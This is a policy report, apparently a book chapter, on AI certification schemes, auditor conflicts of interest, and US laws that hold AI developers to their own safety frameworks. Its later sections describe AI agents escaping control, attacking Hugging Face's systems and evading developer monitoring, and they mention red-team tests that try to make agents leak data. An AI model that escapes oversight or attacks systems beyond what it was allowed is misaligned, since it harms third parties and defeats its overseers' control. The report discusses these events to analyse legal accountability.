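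In September 2025, the British accreditor UKAS was observing audits in Britain, the United States, China and India. Seven certifiers were close to accreditation and another 12 had applied. One of the seven was Schellman, whose chief executive later criticised the White House accord. The British certifier BSI now has accreditation from the British, Dutch and American accreditors (BSI, 2026). Since January 2026, a single world body, the Global Accreditation Cooperation, has managed the arrangement under which accreditors recognise one another's work, according to ANAB's *Global Accreditation Cooperation*.

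### What Rowan's certificate would mean

Suppose Rowan's policy requires a developer to compare the software's error rates for the two groups every three months and a committee to discuss any difference above five percentage points. The auditors read the last four test reports and the committee's minutes, and ask the developer to show them how she ran the latest test. Everything is in order, and Rowan gets its certificate.

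Outside auditors have now confirmed that the tests took place and that someone is responsible for acting on them. This is an improvement on the European self-assessment list, where Rowan could let Nadia answer every question without anyone checking. But the 21-point gap between the two groups' invitation rates remains, and the auditors had no reason to object to it.

Rowan might even keep its certificate if the next test showed a seven-point difference in error rates. The auditors must determine whether Rowan has achieved its objectives, but Rowan chooses them. If it had promised to keep the difference below five points, the auditors would count the result against it. If it had promised only to measure and discuss the difference, minutes showing that it had done so would be enough. A company that wants an easy audit therefore has a reason to set modest goals.

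The certificate also isn't evidence that a product is safe. *CEDAR-42001* (2026), which deals with AI in physical machines such as robotaxis, notes that certification to the standard doesn't cover the safety or security of a deployed system. The certifiers' own rules reflect this limit. The certificate has to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, and Rowan may not put the certification mark on its software or packaging. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) points out that certification doesn't automatically mean a company complies with the AI Act either.

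### How many organisations have one

There is no reliable worldwide count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. ISO's yearly survey covers 16 older standards but not this one. According to Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), the survey recorded 1,474,118 certificates for quality management and 96,709 for information security. AI certificates must be far rarer, since accredited certification began only in 2024 and 2025. In April 2026, BSI wrote that only "a small number" of organisations had been certified.

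BSI, which earns money from certification, also reports that 26% of business leaders in a survey said their organisation was taking steps to align with the standard. This shows some interest, but "taking steps" could mean only buying a copy, so the figure can't be used to estimate how many companies have passed an audit.

### Certificates for products, agents and hospitals

Other schemes examine something closer to the product. In IEEE CertifAIEd, assessors trained and authorised by the engineers' association IEEE check an AI system for transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) compares ten governance instruments and gives this scheme the top grade for measurement and for assurance, but only "partial" for its coverage of a system's life after launch.

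AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents, launched in 2025 by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. It combines an audit of a company's controls with technical tests, in which testers try to make the agent leak data or take harmful actions. An approved auditor reviews the controls every year, and the tests take place at least every three months. Frequent tests suit agents much better than an annual visit, because a supplier may replace the underlying model several times a year. The company behind the standard also arranges insurance for certified agents. Unlike ordinary certifiers, insurers have a reason to want strict tests if they lose money whenever a certified agent causes damage.

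In June 2026 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, introduced a certificate for health organisations that use AI. *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?* (Olsen, 2026) reports that the certificate is for organisations that can demonstrate sound data management, reduction of risk and bias, monitoring, and staff training. It is meant to be within reach of small rural clinics as well as large hospital groups. The Joint Commission's own reviewers normally visit applicants for its certificates, and most of its older certificates last two years. Like ISO/IEC 42001, the new certificate applies to the organisation, so a hospital could hold it and still buy a poor diagnostic tool, though the hospital's monitoring should reveal the problem.

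### A certifier that its clients can leave

All of these schemes depend on companies choosing to apply and pay. Suppose a certifier has 200 clients and earns £30,000 from each over three years. If it refuses a client a certificate, the client may go to a competitor, and the certifier loses £30,000. If it grants an undeserved certificate and the accreditor finds out, it could lose its accreditation and with it £6 million in fees. Leniency is therefore profitable if the chance of losing accreditation is below 1 in 200. The accreditor watches only a few of a certifier's audits, so the chance may well be lower.

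Large certifiers have more reason to be strict, because they have more to lose from a scandal. ISO's rules also remove some of the worst conflicts of interest by barring certifiers from advising their clients on AI management, data protection or risk, and from carrying out their clients' internal audits. These rules would have excluded Alder's consultants, who had helped to design the monitor they reviewed. But certifiers still depend on their clients' fees.

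A pollution experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much an auditor's independence can matter. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. For two years, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan changed this for a randomly selected group of factories. They assigned each factory an auditor at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a common fund, and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements.

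*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) found that auditors under the old arrangement tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Under the new arrangement, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then reduced their pollution. The new arrangement changed several things at once, so the result doesn't show how much random assignment achieved by itself. Emissions are also easier to measure than the quality of a company's AI governance, so a lenient AI audit is probably harder to detect than a false emissions reading.

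### One certificate, four services

A company seeking certification chooses the scope, so its certificate can cover less than it seems to. In November 2024 Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, announced an accredited certificate for four of its AI services, Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe. A year later AWS reported that its first surveillance audit had produced no findings. A customer who remembers only that "Amazon is certified" could wrongly assume that the certificate covers all of Amazon's work with AI.

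Certifying only part of a company at first can be sensible, because few multinationals would apply if the first audit had to cover the whole business. Integral Ad Science, an advertising technology company, later added its tools for measuring attention and detecting fraud to its certificate, according to MediaNews4U's *IAS earns annual ISO 42001:2023 recertification for AI management* (2026).

The rules partly protect against abuse by requiring the certifier to make sure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks "relevant to the AI system", and that the certificate describes the scope without misleading anyone. Rowan would therefore struggle to certify its ranking software while excluding the data that the software learns from. It might still leave out the chatbot that turns people away before they can submit a CV, by calling it a separate system. The certifier could object,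 but Rowan could then take its business to another certifier.

A buyer can read the scope on the certificate, but it is harder to find out which controls Rowan left out. Those are recorded in the statement of applicability, which Rowan can keep private. The certificate only has to give the statement's version number.

### Seals that attract the wrong companies

A certificate can also be worth more to a bad company than to a good one. Suppose a well-known supplier would gain only £20,000 in sales from a certificate because its customers already trust it, while an obscure rival with a poor product would gain £150,000. If the audit costs each £40,000 in fees and paperwork, only the rival will apply. Economists call this adverse selection. The rival would not apply if it also had to spend £200,000 fixing its product to pass. Once buyers notice that only sound products are certified, the certificate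 becomes worth more to the good supplier too.

The best-known evidence concerns TRUSTe, an American company that sold privacy seals to websites. A site could display the seal if it had a privacy policy that met TRUSTe's requirements and promised to follow it. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, the economist Benjamin Edelman tested whether sites with the seal deserved more trust than those without it.

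Edelman compared about 900 certified sites with more than half a million others. SiteAdvisor, a company that Edelman advised, had rated them all using automated tests. Its programs downloaded software from each site to check for spyware, and entered a new email address in the site's forms to see how much junk mail arrived. Of the certified sites, 5.4% were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others, so the seal was a reason for visitors to be more suspicious of a site.

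The 5.4% is only about 50 sites, but a gap this large is very unlikely to have arisen by chance in a sample of 900. Edelman also considered whether certified sites were just more complex businesses with more opportunities to misbehave, but the gap remained among complex commercial sites. Sites with a privacy seal from the Better Business Bureau, which examined applicants more strictly, were no worse than average.

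In TRUSTe's defense, its seal concerned privacy policies, whereas SiteAdvisor looked for spyware and junk mail. A site whose policy said it would send twenty emails a week could send them and still deserve its seal. The seal therefore has the same weakness as Rowan's certificate, because the value of certifying that a company follows its own rules depends heavily on what those rules are.

In November 2014 TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 to settle charges brought by the Federal Trade Commission. According to the complaint, TRUSTe had promised to review certified sites every year but failed to do so in more than 1,000 cases between 2006 and 2013. It had also let clients describe it as a non-profit organisation after it became a commercial company in 2008. The payment was less than $200 for each missed review, which may be less than the reviews would have cost.

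An ISO/IEC 42001 certifier checks much more than TRUSTe did, and a company with no working system for managing AI would find it expensive to pass. Adverse selection should therefore be weaker. But the standard requires good management rather than a good product, so it gives little protection against a well-organised company whose software works badly. Nobody has yet repeated Edelman's test for AI certificates, and doing so would be difficult because there are so few of them.

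*Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), from the British government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, offers an opposite view of who applies. It suggests that some companies seek certification because of their values or to stand out from competitors, while moderately interested companies need a commercial reason and the least interested may need regulation. The two accounts can both be right, because a strict and expensive scheme will mostly attract the first group, while a cheap one will attract any company that needs to look respectable.

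### Certifying results instead of procedures

Papakonstantinou and colleagues, writing in July 2026 for the Digital Trust Council, want to certify what AI does for people. They distinguish responsible AI, which concerns a company's internal procedures, from trustworthy AI, which outsiders can verify by its results. They think a decade of work on responsible AI has not led the market to reward trustworthy AI.

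Papakonstantinou and colleagues also begin with adverse selection, but draw a different lesson from it. The economist George Akerlof showed in 1970 that if buyers can't tell good used cars from bad ones ("lemons"), they won't pay extra for a good one, and the owners of good cars have little reason to sell. Papakonstantinou and colleagues think AI has the same problem, and cite a survey of 56 venture capital investors in which 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

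They argue that publishing more information won't solve this, because a company that documents its weaknesses helps regulators, competitors and people who want to sue it, while a rival that publishes nothing avoids these disadvantages. An independent certifier could examine the weaknesses and publish only a grade. Edelman's study shows that an unreliable grade can leave buyers worse informed than no grade at all, though it doesn't refute their argument.

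None of the ten instruments they compared required evidence that a system benefits anyone. They gave ISO/IEC 42001 the top grade for assurance but "none" for both impact and its value as a signal to the market. The grade for impact is hard to dispute, but the one for market value seems too harsh, since AWS and many others advertise their certificates to customers.

The proposed scheme would examine deployed systems throughout their life and certify them at different levels, as LEED does for green buildings. A company could reach the lowest level with evidence that careful developers already collect, such as test results and incident records. The higher levels would require proof of benefits, and the people affected would help define what counts as a benefit.

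For Rowan, an assessor might follow what happened to 2,000 applicants over a year, including those the software rejected. This would expose the 21-point gap, but it would be difficult because Rowan doesn't know how the rejected applicants would have performed. Someone would also have to choose a definition of fairness before the assessor could award a grade.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that the necessary measurements don't exist yet. They reply that the first level of certification can use existing evidence and the requirements can rise later. The second is that law would be preferable. They reply that legislation is slow and certification can work alongside it. The third is that buyers may not care. They concede that a certificate will achieve little unless buyers, investors or insurers demand it. They point to SOC 2, an audit of how companies protect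 customer data, which became almost compulsory in the United States because large customers refused to buy without it.

A drawback of that example is that suppliers have a reason to look for the quickest and cheapest audit when customers demand a certificate but never read the report. Certifying results would largely prevent adverse selection, because a poor product would fail, and it would make a narrow scope harder to defend. It would not by itself fix the first weakness. The proposal bars certifiers with conflicts of interest, but its five design requirements don't settle who should choose and pay the certifier.

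### Why Britain is starting with the auditors

The British government has concentrated on the quality of the assessors. In September 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published the *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, a plan for the market in AI assurance (services that test or check AI). The roadmap counts 524 companies in this market, which contributed about £1 billion to the economy in 2024. DSIT thinks this could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035, so the plan is meant to promote the industry as well as supervise it.

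DSIT considered three ways to raise quality, which ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025) describes:

| Approach | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Certify or register individual professionals | Clients can see who is qualified, and auditors get a career path | Courses and examinations barely exist, and AI changes quickly |
| Certify particular processes, such as a bias audit | Audits become more consistent fairly soon | The cost could exclude small firms, and fixed rules may become outdated |
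| Accredit whole assurance firms | UKAS can confirm that a firm is competent and impartial | There are too few technical standards to judge firms against |

The third drawback is consistent with UKAS already accrediting firms that certify management systems, because those firms have ISO/IEC 42001 to work with. There is much less agreement on how to test whether a model is fair or safe, so an accreditor would have few agreed standards for judging a testing firm.

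DSIT therefore gave priority to certifying people and treated the other two approaches as longer-term goals, as Burges Salmon's *Trusted third party AI assurance DSIT roadmap* explains. It also thought that regulating the profession would be premature. A consortium chaired by BCS, the British professional body for computing, began work in June 2026. In its first year, it is due to write a voluntary code of ethics, describe the skills that different jobs need, and work out what information clients should give their assessors. Professional certificates will come later, first for AI auditors because their field is the most mature, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026).

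The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit found that in other industries, certification was consistently among the last parts of a governance system to mature, after principles, standards and methods of assessment. If certificates were issued before those had matured, certifiers would test whatever is easy to test.

The plan would help most with incompetent auditors, who are a problem even without conflicts of interest. It could also reduce the first of the three problems. If AI auditors could lose a valuable professional registration for approving a bad system, as negligent doctors can lose their licences, they would have a personal reason to resist pressure from clients. A voluntary code won't have that effect, because an auditor expelled for breaking it could keep working. The rules on information should make it harder for clients to withhold evidence, but clients could still choose a narrow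 scope, and weak companies could still buy a seal.

### Taking the choice away from the company

American proposals go further. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties organisation in Washington, published two analyses of them in September 2026. One, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026*, says that outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in expertise that a company lacks. It also warns that designing a test that reliably measures what it is supposed to remains "notoriously difficult", and that experts disagree about which risks matter most.

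CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* describes several kinds of proposal. Some would require audits of particular uses of AI. Others would create a market of "independent verification organizations", private bodies that certify models against specific requirements. Connecticut passed a law for a pilot programme of this kind in June 2026. Some states limit the liability of companies that follow a named standard. Other proposals would set up a single testing organisation, have a government body approve systems before release, or place outside reviewers within AI companies.

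To guard against the ways it thinks such schemes can fail, CDT says an assessment must examine the main sources of risk and the harms that affect people most, and must protect the public more than it protects AI companies. A certificate that shields a company from lawsuits after a superficial audit would fail the last condition, even if the audit report were entirely accurate.

The proposals differ in which of the three weaknesses they would cure:

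| Proposal | Client chooses and pays | Client sets the scope | Weak firms gain most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification of results | Only partly | Largely cured, because assessors examine the system in use | Largely cured, if the tests are sound |
| British plan for professionals | Partly, once auditors can lose a registration | Only partly | Not cured |
| Compulsory audits of certain uses | Not cured unless someone else assigns the auditor | Cured if the law defines the scope well | Cured, because every company must take part |
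| Private verification organisations | Not cured if companies can choose among them | Depends on the requirements | Cured only if the tests are hard to pass |
| Single testing organisation | Choice removed, though companies may still pay | Cured if it sets the tests | Cured if the tests are compulsory or hard to pass |
| Government approval before release | Cured | Cured if the law covers the whole system | Cured, because nobody can opt out |
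| Reviewers inside companies | Depends on who appoints them | Largely cured, if they can go anywhere | Cured only if every company must accept them |

Government approval scores best here, but it also makes mistakes more harmful. Buyers can switch certifiers if a private one uses a bad fairness test, but if the government uses that test, every company must build software to pass it, and a good product that fails can't be sold. Given the poor tests CDT describes, this is a serious objection to requiring government approval for all AI, though a weaker one to requiring it for a few dangerous uses.

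The Gujarat arrangement would require much less knowledge about AI. Companies could pay their fees into a common fund, and an accreditor such as UKAS could assign each of them a certifier from its approved list and repeat a few audits every year. Rowan would still choose to apply, and its certificate would still describe only its management, but a certifier that found fault with Rowan would no longer risk losing it as a client. Because the scheme is voluntary, however, a company that dislikes its assigned certifier could give up the certificate or buy a different one. The accreditor would therefore need large buyers, such as government departments, to accept only certificates issued this way.

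## How American law can hold companies to voluntary statements

A company that never applies for a certificate still makes claims about itself in advertisements, safety policies and pledges to governments. Under American law, these claims can have consequences even if no law required them. A company that breaks a public promise may have deceived its customers. Some states protect companies from liability if they follow a voluntary framework, and others require the largest AI developers to publish their safety rules and follow them.

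### When a broken promise is deception

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive commercial practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it. Under the definition the FTC gave in 1983, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers who interpret it reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or how they use it. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

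Alder, the developer that picked a lenient auditor for its agents, could publish either of two sentences and then release a model that no outsider has examined:

| What the FTC must show | "We value trust" | "An outside body tests every model before release" |
|---|---|---|
| The statement is likely to mislead | Hardly, because it describes an attitude | Yes, customers will believe that someone tested this model |
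| Customers read it reasonably | Most will take it for advertising | Yes, the sentence has one natural meaning |
| It affects their decisions | Very hard to show | Probably, since a hospital buying an agent would want to know |

Lawyers call the first sentence puffery, and the FTC seldom pursues it. The second leaves some room for argument. If Alder's consultants had read the alarm log for the new model, Alder might call that a test. But the claim would be judged by what a reasonable customer understood by the word. The FTC and the courts have the authority to decide that, while nobody has the same authority over the White House accord.

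If a company makes a promise honestly but fails to keep it a year later, the promise can still mislead, because each new customer reads it on the company's website as a description of what the company does now. Since the late 1990s, the FTC has used this reasoning against companies that broke their privacy promises. Alder could most easily avoid such a claim by deleting the promise before it releases the model.

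The law therefore rewards vagueness. Suppose the exact promise would bring Alder $2 million a year in extra sales, and getting caught breaking it would cost $30 million in legal fees and lost customers. If Alder thinks it has a one in ten chance of skipping a test under deadline pressure and getting caught, the promise has an expected cost of $3 million, and its lawyers will recommend "we value trust" instead. Birch, the developer that hired thorough evaluators, might put the chance at one in a hundred. Its expected cost would then be $300,000, so the promise would be worth making. Buyers who understood this would be suspicious of any company that stayed vague, but most buyers don't read safety pages that closely.

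Deception law also protects only people who might have relied on the statement. If Alder's agent breaks into the computers of a hospital that never bought anything from Alder, the hospital can't claim that an advertisement misled it. The FTC could instead allege that Alder's conduct was unfair. It would not have to prove that Alder had broken a promise, but it would have to show that the conduct caused consumers substantial harm, that they could not reasonably have avoided the harm, and that no benefit outweighed it.

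### The FTC's cases and its 2026 inquiries

In December 2024 the FTC announced a settlement with IntelliVision, a company that advertised its facial recognition software as free of gender and racial bias. The commission alleged that IntelliVision lacked evidence for this claim. The FTC cited tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, in which the software's error rates varied with people's sex and region of birth. IntelliVision had also claimed to have trained the software on millions of faces, but according to the FTC it had used images of about 100,000 people.

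The resulting order forbids IntelliVision to make such claims without competent testing. No court ruled on the evidence, because IntelliVision settled. If the company had advertised only a "commitment to fairness", the commission would have had almost nothing to test.

IntelliVision paid no fine. The FTC generally can't fine a company for its first deceptive statement under Section 5, but it can obtain an order and then seek more than $50,000 for each breach of that order. TRUSTe's settlement over its neglected privacy seals was also small, at $200,000.

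Walker (2026) reported in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* that the commission was investigating both companies by the end of September 2026. On 14 October it sent each company a document demand that ran to more than 50 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The commission asked about security incidents and safeguards, and requested marketing materials and privacy policies. Investigators need both kinds of information for a deception case, because they have to compare what a company told customers with what it did. An earlier demand to OpenAI similarly covered all the company's statements about the limitations and risks of its products, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit.

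According to the Axios report that Bot Mutiny summarises, the commission also planned to make leading AI executives testify about their products. It has not yet accused either company of breaking the law.

Attorneys general can also sue under their states' consumer protection laws, which often allow fines for a first offence. In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Four of its ten counts allege deceptive and unfair practices, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*.

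### NIST's framework and its treatment of culture

Unlike deception law, a safe harbour gives a company a reason to adopt a voluntary text. American legislators have mostly chosen NIST's AI Risk Management Framework for this purpose. Congress ordered NIST to write it, and the agency published it in January 2023 after 18 months of work. NIST asked the public for information, circulated a concept paper and two drafts, and held three workshops. It received about 400 sets of comments from more than 240 organisations.

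NIST decided the final wording itself, so no participant could veto a sentence, whereas members of the European expert group in effect could. The participants also had less to disagree about, because NIST calls the framework voluntary and lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate.

The framework divides the work into four functions. If Rowan applied the framework to its hiring software, it would first *map* the setting, including who the software affects and how it could harm them. It would then *measure* the risks, for instance by comparing error rates between groups, and *manage* them by deciding which to reduce and which to accept. The fourth function, *govern*, covers the policies, roles and habits that the other three depend on.

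NIST treats culture as something an organisation can deliberately create. One outcome under "govern" is that teams are "committed to a culture that considers and communicates AI risk". NIST breaks this down into policies that encourage critical thinking and a "safety-first mindset", teams that document risks and tell others about them, and arrangements for testing and for sharing information about incidents. An assessor can check the documents and arrangements fairly easily, but the mindset is much harder to check because Rowan could have a policy that encourages critical thinking and still ignore everyone who practised it.

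### Texas gives the framework legal weight

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It forbids companies to develop or deploy AI with certain intentions, such as inciting people to harm themselves or discriminating unlawfully against a protected group. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, and must first give the company 60 days to correct a violation. Fines for a violation that a company can't correct range from $80,000 to $200,000.

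Under the safe harbour, a company is not liable under the Act if it discovers a violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's guidance on generative AI or another recognised framework for managing AI risk. Suppose a manager at Rowan's Texas office secretly sets the software to reject applicants from group B, and Rowan discovers this through an internal review. If Rowan can show that it follows such a framework, it avoids the fine. The rejected applicants could still sue under ordinary discrimination law.

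Texas gives some protection to a company that looks hard for its own faults. This is a sensible answer to a problem with the European self-assessment list, where Owen's honest answers could hurt Rowan in court.

The protection matters less than it seems to, because the Act prohibits so little. Under it, unequal results alone don't prove intent to discriminate, so Rowan would hardly need a defence for its 21-point gap. "Substantially complies" is also hard to apply to a framework without pass marks. The attorney general and Rowan could disagree about whether ten minutes of discussion counts as measuring a risk, and a court would have to decide.

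Texas law also refers to the most recent version of NIST's guidance, so the federal government can change what Texas rewards without the state's agreement. In July 2025 the Trump administration called in its AI plan for NIST to remove references to diversity, misinformation and climate change from the framework.

### Colorado replaced its safe harbour before anyone could use it

Colorado's 2024 AI law would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI in decisions about jobs, loans and similar matters. A company that found and corrected a violation would have had a defence if it followed NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001. This combination was stronger than Texas's because the defence protected companies from liability under a demanding duty.

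Colorado's AI Act never took effect. The legislature postponed it, then repealed and replaced it on 14 May 2026 (LawFuel, *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act*, 2026). The replacement, SB 26-189, is narrower and applies from 1 January 2027 (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026).

Under the new law, a company must tell people before it uses automated technology to help make an important decision about them. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain it in plain language, including the technology's role. The person can correct wrong data and ask for a meaningful human review. This is close to the bank's letter in the first section. It's also more useful to a rejected applicant than a framework, because she learns what happened and can do something about it.

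Until 2030, the law protects companies in a different way, by giving them 60 days to correct most violations. Only the attorney general can enforce it, so applicants can't sue under it.

When businesses asked for more time to comply, the attorney general's office replied that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, objects that such a policy statement doesn't bind future decisions and leaves its main terms undefined. The Chamber asked for a grace period or, failing that, for the policy to become part of the rules. It was right not to rely on a promise that the attorney general could withdraw, and critics of voluntary AI pledges make the same complaint about companies' promises.

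The start date for enforcement is less certain. Musk's xAI sued over the 2024 law in April, and Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was suspended as a result.

### Laws that make companies follow their own rules

California and New York address the vagueness problem by taking away the option of saying nothing. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. New York's RAISE Act follows on 1 January 2027, according to AI Law Tracker. The final versions are similar:

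| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations | Developers of similar size |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours |
| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new office in the financial regulator to oversee developers |
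| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Whistleblowers | Special protection for staff who work on serious risks | No special rules; the state's general employment law applies |

California's SB 53 requires a developer's framework to cover, among other things, how the developer decides that a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does to reduce the risk, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it protects model weights. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It does not set a minimum level of safety for models.

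Suppose Birch is large enough to fall under SB 53, and its framework promises that outside evaluators will attack every new model for 30 days before release. If Birch releases a model after only ten days of this testing because a rival is about to launch a similar product, it has broken the law, even if the model is harmless and no customer ever read the framework. Unlike the FTC, the attorney general doesn't have to show that the promise was material or that anybody believed it.

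But Birch can also comply by changing its promise from "30 days" to "10 days" before the release. It must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so journalists and customers can at least see that it lowered its standard and judge its explanation. Alder can avoid even this scrutiny by writing from the start that it tests models "for an appropriate period". Both companies would be obeying the law, because it requires each company to follow a text it wrote itself.

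California had earlier considered a stricter bill, SB 1047. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, it would have barred developers from using models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and would have created a state board to oversee them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that SB 53 itself became weaker after technology industry lobbying. An earlier draft would eventually have required yearly outside audits.

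In a letter to the governor, OpenAI (2025) also asked for a safe harbour, under which California would treat developers as compliant if they signed the European code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. *The Safe Harbor Trap*, a blog post by nomadsvagabonds, objected that this would replace the state's authority with someone else's framework. The objection is strongest for federal agreements, which a later administration could weaken or abandon. Under the final law, federal rules can substitute for California's only for incident reporting.

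### Who decides what a framework means

The first public dispute over SB 53 was about interpretation. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Fortune (2026) quoted OpenAI as saying it was "confident in our compliance".

OpenAI had rated the model's hacking abilities as "high". The watchdog argued that under the framework this rating required extra safeguards against a model acting on its own aims. OpenAI replied that the wording, which it had written itself, was ambiguous, and that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work independently for long periods. Under that reading, OpenAI had not violated the framework.

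When one party drafted a contract alone, courts often interpret ambiguous terms against that party, and a court could treat safety frameworks the same way. Developers would then have a reason to write clearly, but also to promise less. No court has decided whether the rule applies to safety frameworks, and California's attorney general has not announced a penalty under SB 53.

The maximum penalty of $1 million is only 0.2% of a year's sales for a company with revenue of $500 million, and the largest developers earn many times that amount. If an early release is worth $20 million in additional sales, a developer that cares only about money will break its framework and pay the penalty.

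Outside auditors could help provide evidence. A law in Illinois requires large developers to undergo an independent audit every year. California has started by regulating auditors, with two laws passed in September 2026 that set criteria for independent verification organisations and require a registry of AI auditors by 2029. After that, only registered auditors may carry out the audits the law covers, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both laws, while a software industry association warned that California would end up with its own separate regime.

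An auditor can establish that Birch tested for ten days instead of 30, but can't make Birch promise 30. A legislature has to set that standard. California may be moving in this direction, since the governor's office announced "next steps on mandatory safety standards" in November (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

### Protection for people who report a breach

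Employees are often the only people who know that a company ignored its framework. SB 53 prohibits retaliation against employees responsible for assessing or managing the most serious risks. These employees may report a specific and substantial danger, or a violation of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior with power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel for internal reports and update the employee every month on their response. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue.

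SB 53's protection doesn't cover an engineer in another department who sees the evidence, though California's general whistleblower law might. It also depends on whom the employee tells. Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed, was told that the problem was how he had communicated with the outside evaluator METR. METR is neither an authority nor a superior, so SB 53 would probably not protect such a conversation, even if it was useful for safety.

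### California's suit over the Hugging Face break-in

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes hundreds of agents attacking for about two and a half days. OpenAI claims it learned of the attack only days later, from Hugging Face. It also told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

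Bonta cited two old, general laws on the first page, not SB 53. One is the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits misleading business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested dangerous models under strict control, while it ignored its own internal policies and missed signs that agents had escaped. The other is public nuisance law, which lets a court order someone to stop endangering the public. The nuisance claim could succeed even if OpenAI had never made a promise.

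SB 53 is poorly suited to the break-in because, with few exceptions, it requires developers to report an incident only if it caused death, injury or a catastrophe, and the break-in caused none of these. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* mentions recent assessments that state laws may be poorly equipped for such events. According to Goryachev's *OpenAI Asks California to Strengthen SB 53* (2026), OpenAI asked California in August to extend the law to the monitoring of models during training and testing. OpenAI had opposed the law a year earlier.

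In the complaint, Bonta also blames the attack on "an internal culture at OpenAI that prioritizes growth" over safety. A court can look at messages in which managers overruled a warning, and it can order the company to give someone the power to stop a test, though it can't order the company to have better values. The lawsuit may produce better evidence about OpenAI's culture than any survey or pledge has, because both sides can demand documents from each other.

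Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in September and says he has so far received only public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he also said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. Even if that is true, it is a weak defence to a charge of deception, because Bonta could also sue other companies that had the same problem and claimed to have it under control.

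*California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the state wants a court order, the profits from the alleged misconduct, and fines of $2,500 per violation. The total depends on what counts as a violation. OpenAI would owe $50,000 if the court counted 20 misleading statements, but $2.5 billion if it counted a million misled Californian users. California's courts have sometimes counted many violations. In 2022, an appeal court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, based on the number of misleading communications.

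Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a non-profit, sued OpenAI in September under California's computer crime law. The suit also relies on a state law, in force since January, that bars companies from arguing that their AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". The claims don't depend on any promise, so a developer could not avoid this kind of liability by keeping its public statements vague.

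Bonta can also hold OpenAI to a binding agreement he signed with it in 2025, when he cleared the company's restructuring. Its security commitments included an internal committee to review the safety of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI accepted these terms because it needed his approval, which gave him leverage that the King did not have at Dumfries House.

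### How courts or Congress could undo the state laws

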